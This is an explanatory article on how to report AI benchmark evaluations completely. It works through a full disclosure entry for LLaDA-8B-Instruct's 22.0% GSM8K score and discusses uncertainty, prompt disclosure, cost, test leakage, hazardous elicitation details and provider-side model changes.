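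It is unclear how the system cards of late 2026 would score on STREAM. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed, but their sample covers only a few months of 2025 and one area of risk. A higher score would not necessarily mean better testing, because STREAM measures how well a company describes an evaluation, and an honest description of a poor evaluation could get full marks.

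### A complete entry for one score

LogicDiff's starting score, "22.0% on GSM8K", shows what a complete entry would contain. The table combines what Aman reports with what follows from it:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | LLaDA-8B-Instruct, 8 billion parameters, weights unchanged. Exact release: unknown |
| Date of the tests | Unknown (published March 2026) |
| Questions | All 1,319 GSM8K test problems |
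| Prompt text | Unknown, including whether it asked for reasoning |
| Examples and their source | None |
| Settings | Most confident tokens first, 256 steps. Temperature: unknown |
| Limits | 256 tokens per answer, about half the usual limit or less |
| Tools and scaffold | None mentioned |
| Answer extraction | Unknown |
| Trials | Apparently one answer per problem |
| Result | 290 correct, or 22.0% |
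| Uncertainty | Not reported. From the counts, a 95% confidence interval of 19.8 to 24.2% |
| Prompts tried | Unknown |

The confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 2.2 points, on either side of the score. It accounts for luck in which problems the benchmark contains, but not for the choice of prompt, which matters far more here. The interval is about 4 points wide, whereas the same model scored 48 points higher with eight examples and a longer limit. A separate NIST publication, AI 800-3, proposes a statistical method that often measures the uncertainty of benchmark scores more precisely, and illustrates it with results from 22 models. But no calculation on answers to a single prompt can show how the model would have scored with another.

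Most of the missing details would be easy to add, and two could change what the score means. If the extraction rule missed correct answers, 22.0% understates how many problems the model solved. If the prompt asked for a bare number, the model may have had no chance to reason. The entry for the 70.0% score would need the text and source of the eight examples. Aman doesn't give these either, and notes only that the set-up matches LLaDA's official evaluation.

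The number of prompts tried matters most for a score that an evaluator presents as good. Aman's 22.0% is a fair sample of careless use if he used the first prompt that came to mind, but it greatly overstates the model's ability without examples if it was the best of 20. A reader also needs to know whether the evaluator put the same effort into both methods.

In a paper, the entry could take two sentences and a link to the files:

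> LLaDA-8B-Instruct solved 290 of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems (22.0%, 95% confidence interval 19.8–24.2%) in one run on [date], with no examples in the prompt and a limit of 256 tokens and 256 steps. We used the first of [number] prompts we tried and extracted each answer using [rule].

For a test of a commercial model, the entry would also need the provider, the reasoning effort and whether safeguards were on. If the model refused some questions, or another model answered in its place, the evaluator should report how many questions were affected.

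### Cost

Most of the entry takes almost no time or money to produce, because the harness already has the prompt, the settings and the outputs and only needs to save them. Running tests under more conditions takes much more, but disclosure doesn't require it. An evaluator with the budget to test only one prompt can report that prompt and state that it was the only one tested.

Extra tests may also take less time than expected. At Aman's reported speed of 0.18 problems per second, the default method needs about two hours for all of GSM8K. Testing how much the shorter token limit mattered would require a zero-shot run with 512 tokens, which might take a few hours more. For an agent that uses 50 million tokens per task, the same kind of check could be too expensive. The network does not establish which steps evaluators with little money should prioritize.

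Holding questions back for the final score makes that score less precise, which is a bigger problem on small benchmarks. A score near 60% on a quarter of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions would have a standard error of about 7 points. It might be better to tune the prompt on similar questions from elsewhere and keep all 198 for the final test.

### Leaked questions and hazardous methods

Publishing prompts could also put test questions into the training data of later models, which would then score well from memory. This is a good reason not to publish a private benchmark in full, but it doesn't justify withholding the template, the settings or the extraction rule, which don't contain the questions. The examples usually come from a separate training set, so they can be published too. Reed and colleagues recommend including one sample question, which carries much less risk than releasing the whole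 set.

Running the tests can expose far more. An audit of 255 studies of ChatGPT, cited by Gringras and Salahshoor, estimated that researchers had given it and related models about 4.7 million benchmark samples within a year. An evaluator who worries about leaks should also check what the provider may do with the questions it receives.

Publishing prompts is a more serious problem for tests of dangerous abilities, because a prompt that gets a model to help with a biological weapon could be useful to someone who wants to build one. A developer may also regard its elicitation methods as trade secrets. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave the sensitive details out of the report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body.

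This is a reasonable compromise, but it requires the public to trust an organization instead of seeing the evidence. The statement is weak evidence if the reviewers had only a few days or saw only what the company chose to show them, so it should say what they had access to and what they checked. The exemption should be narrow. The wording of a successful attack may be hazardous, but the number of attempts, the token budget and the model version rarely are, and those details are often sufficient to show whether a low score came from a serious effort.

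### Changes by the provider

Even a full record may not be enough to repeat a test. Providers update and withdraw models. The network also warns that companies offering the same model may run it with different context lengths or store its weights less precisely, which can change its abilities. Even at temperature 0, the same prompt can produce different answers because of how a provider batches requests.

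If a report records its prompt, settings and scoring, a second evaluator who uses the same prompt and gets a different score can rule out the prompt as the cause. If the settings and scoring also match, the provider becomes a likely explanation instead of one of many.

The network recommends comparing results on the exploratory questions with published scores to check for a faulty or weakened version of the model. But the two to five questions it suggests would reveal only a severe fault. A model whose accuracy had fallen from 90% to 70% would get an average of 3.5 out of five right instead of 4.5, a difference that chance could easily hide. With 100 questions, the same fall would be obvious.

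Saving a model's outputs is the best protection against losing access to the model. Pushkin and colleagues separated arithmetic errors from extraction errors by scoring the same solutions in two ways, and anyone with an evaluator's saved outputs could do the same years after the model is no longer available. Saved outputs help less when the provider hides the model's reasoning, because an outsider could rescore the final answers but not find out how the model reached them.
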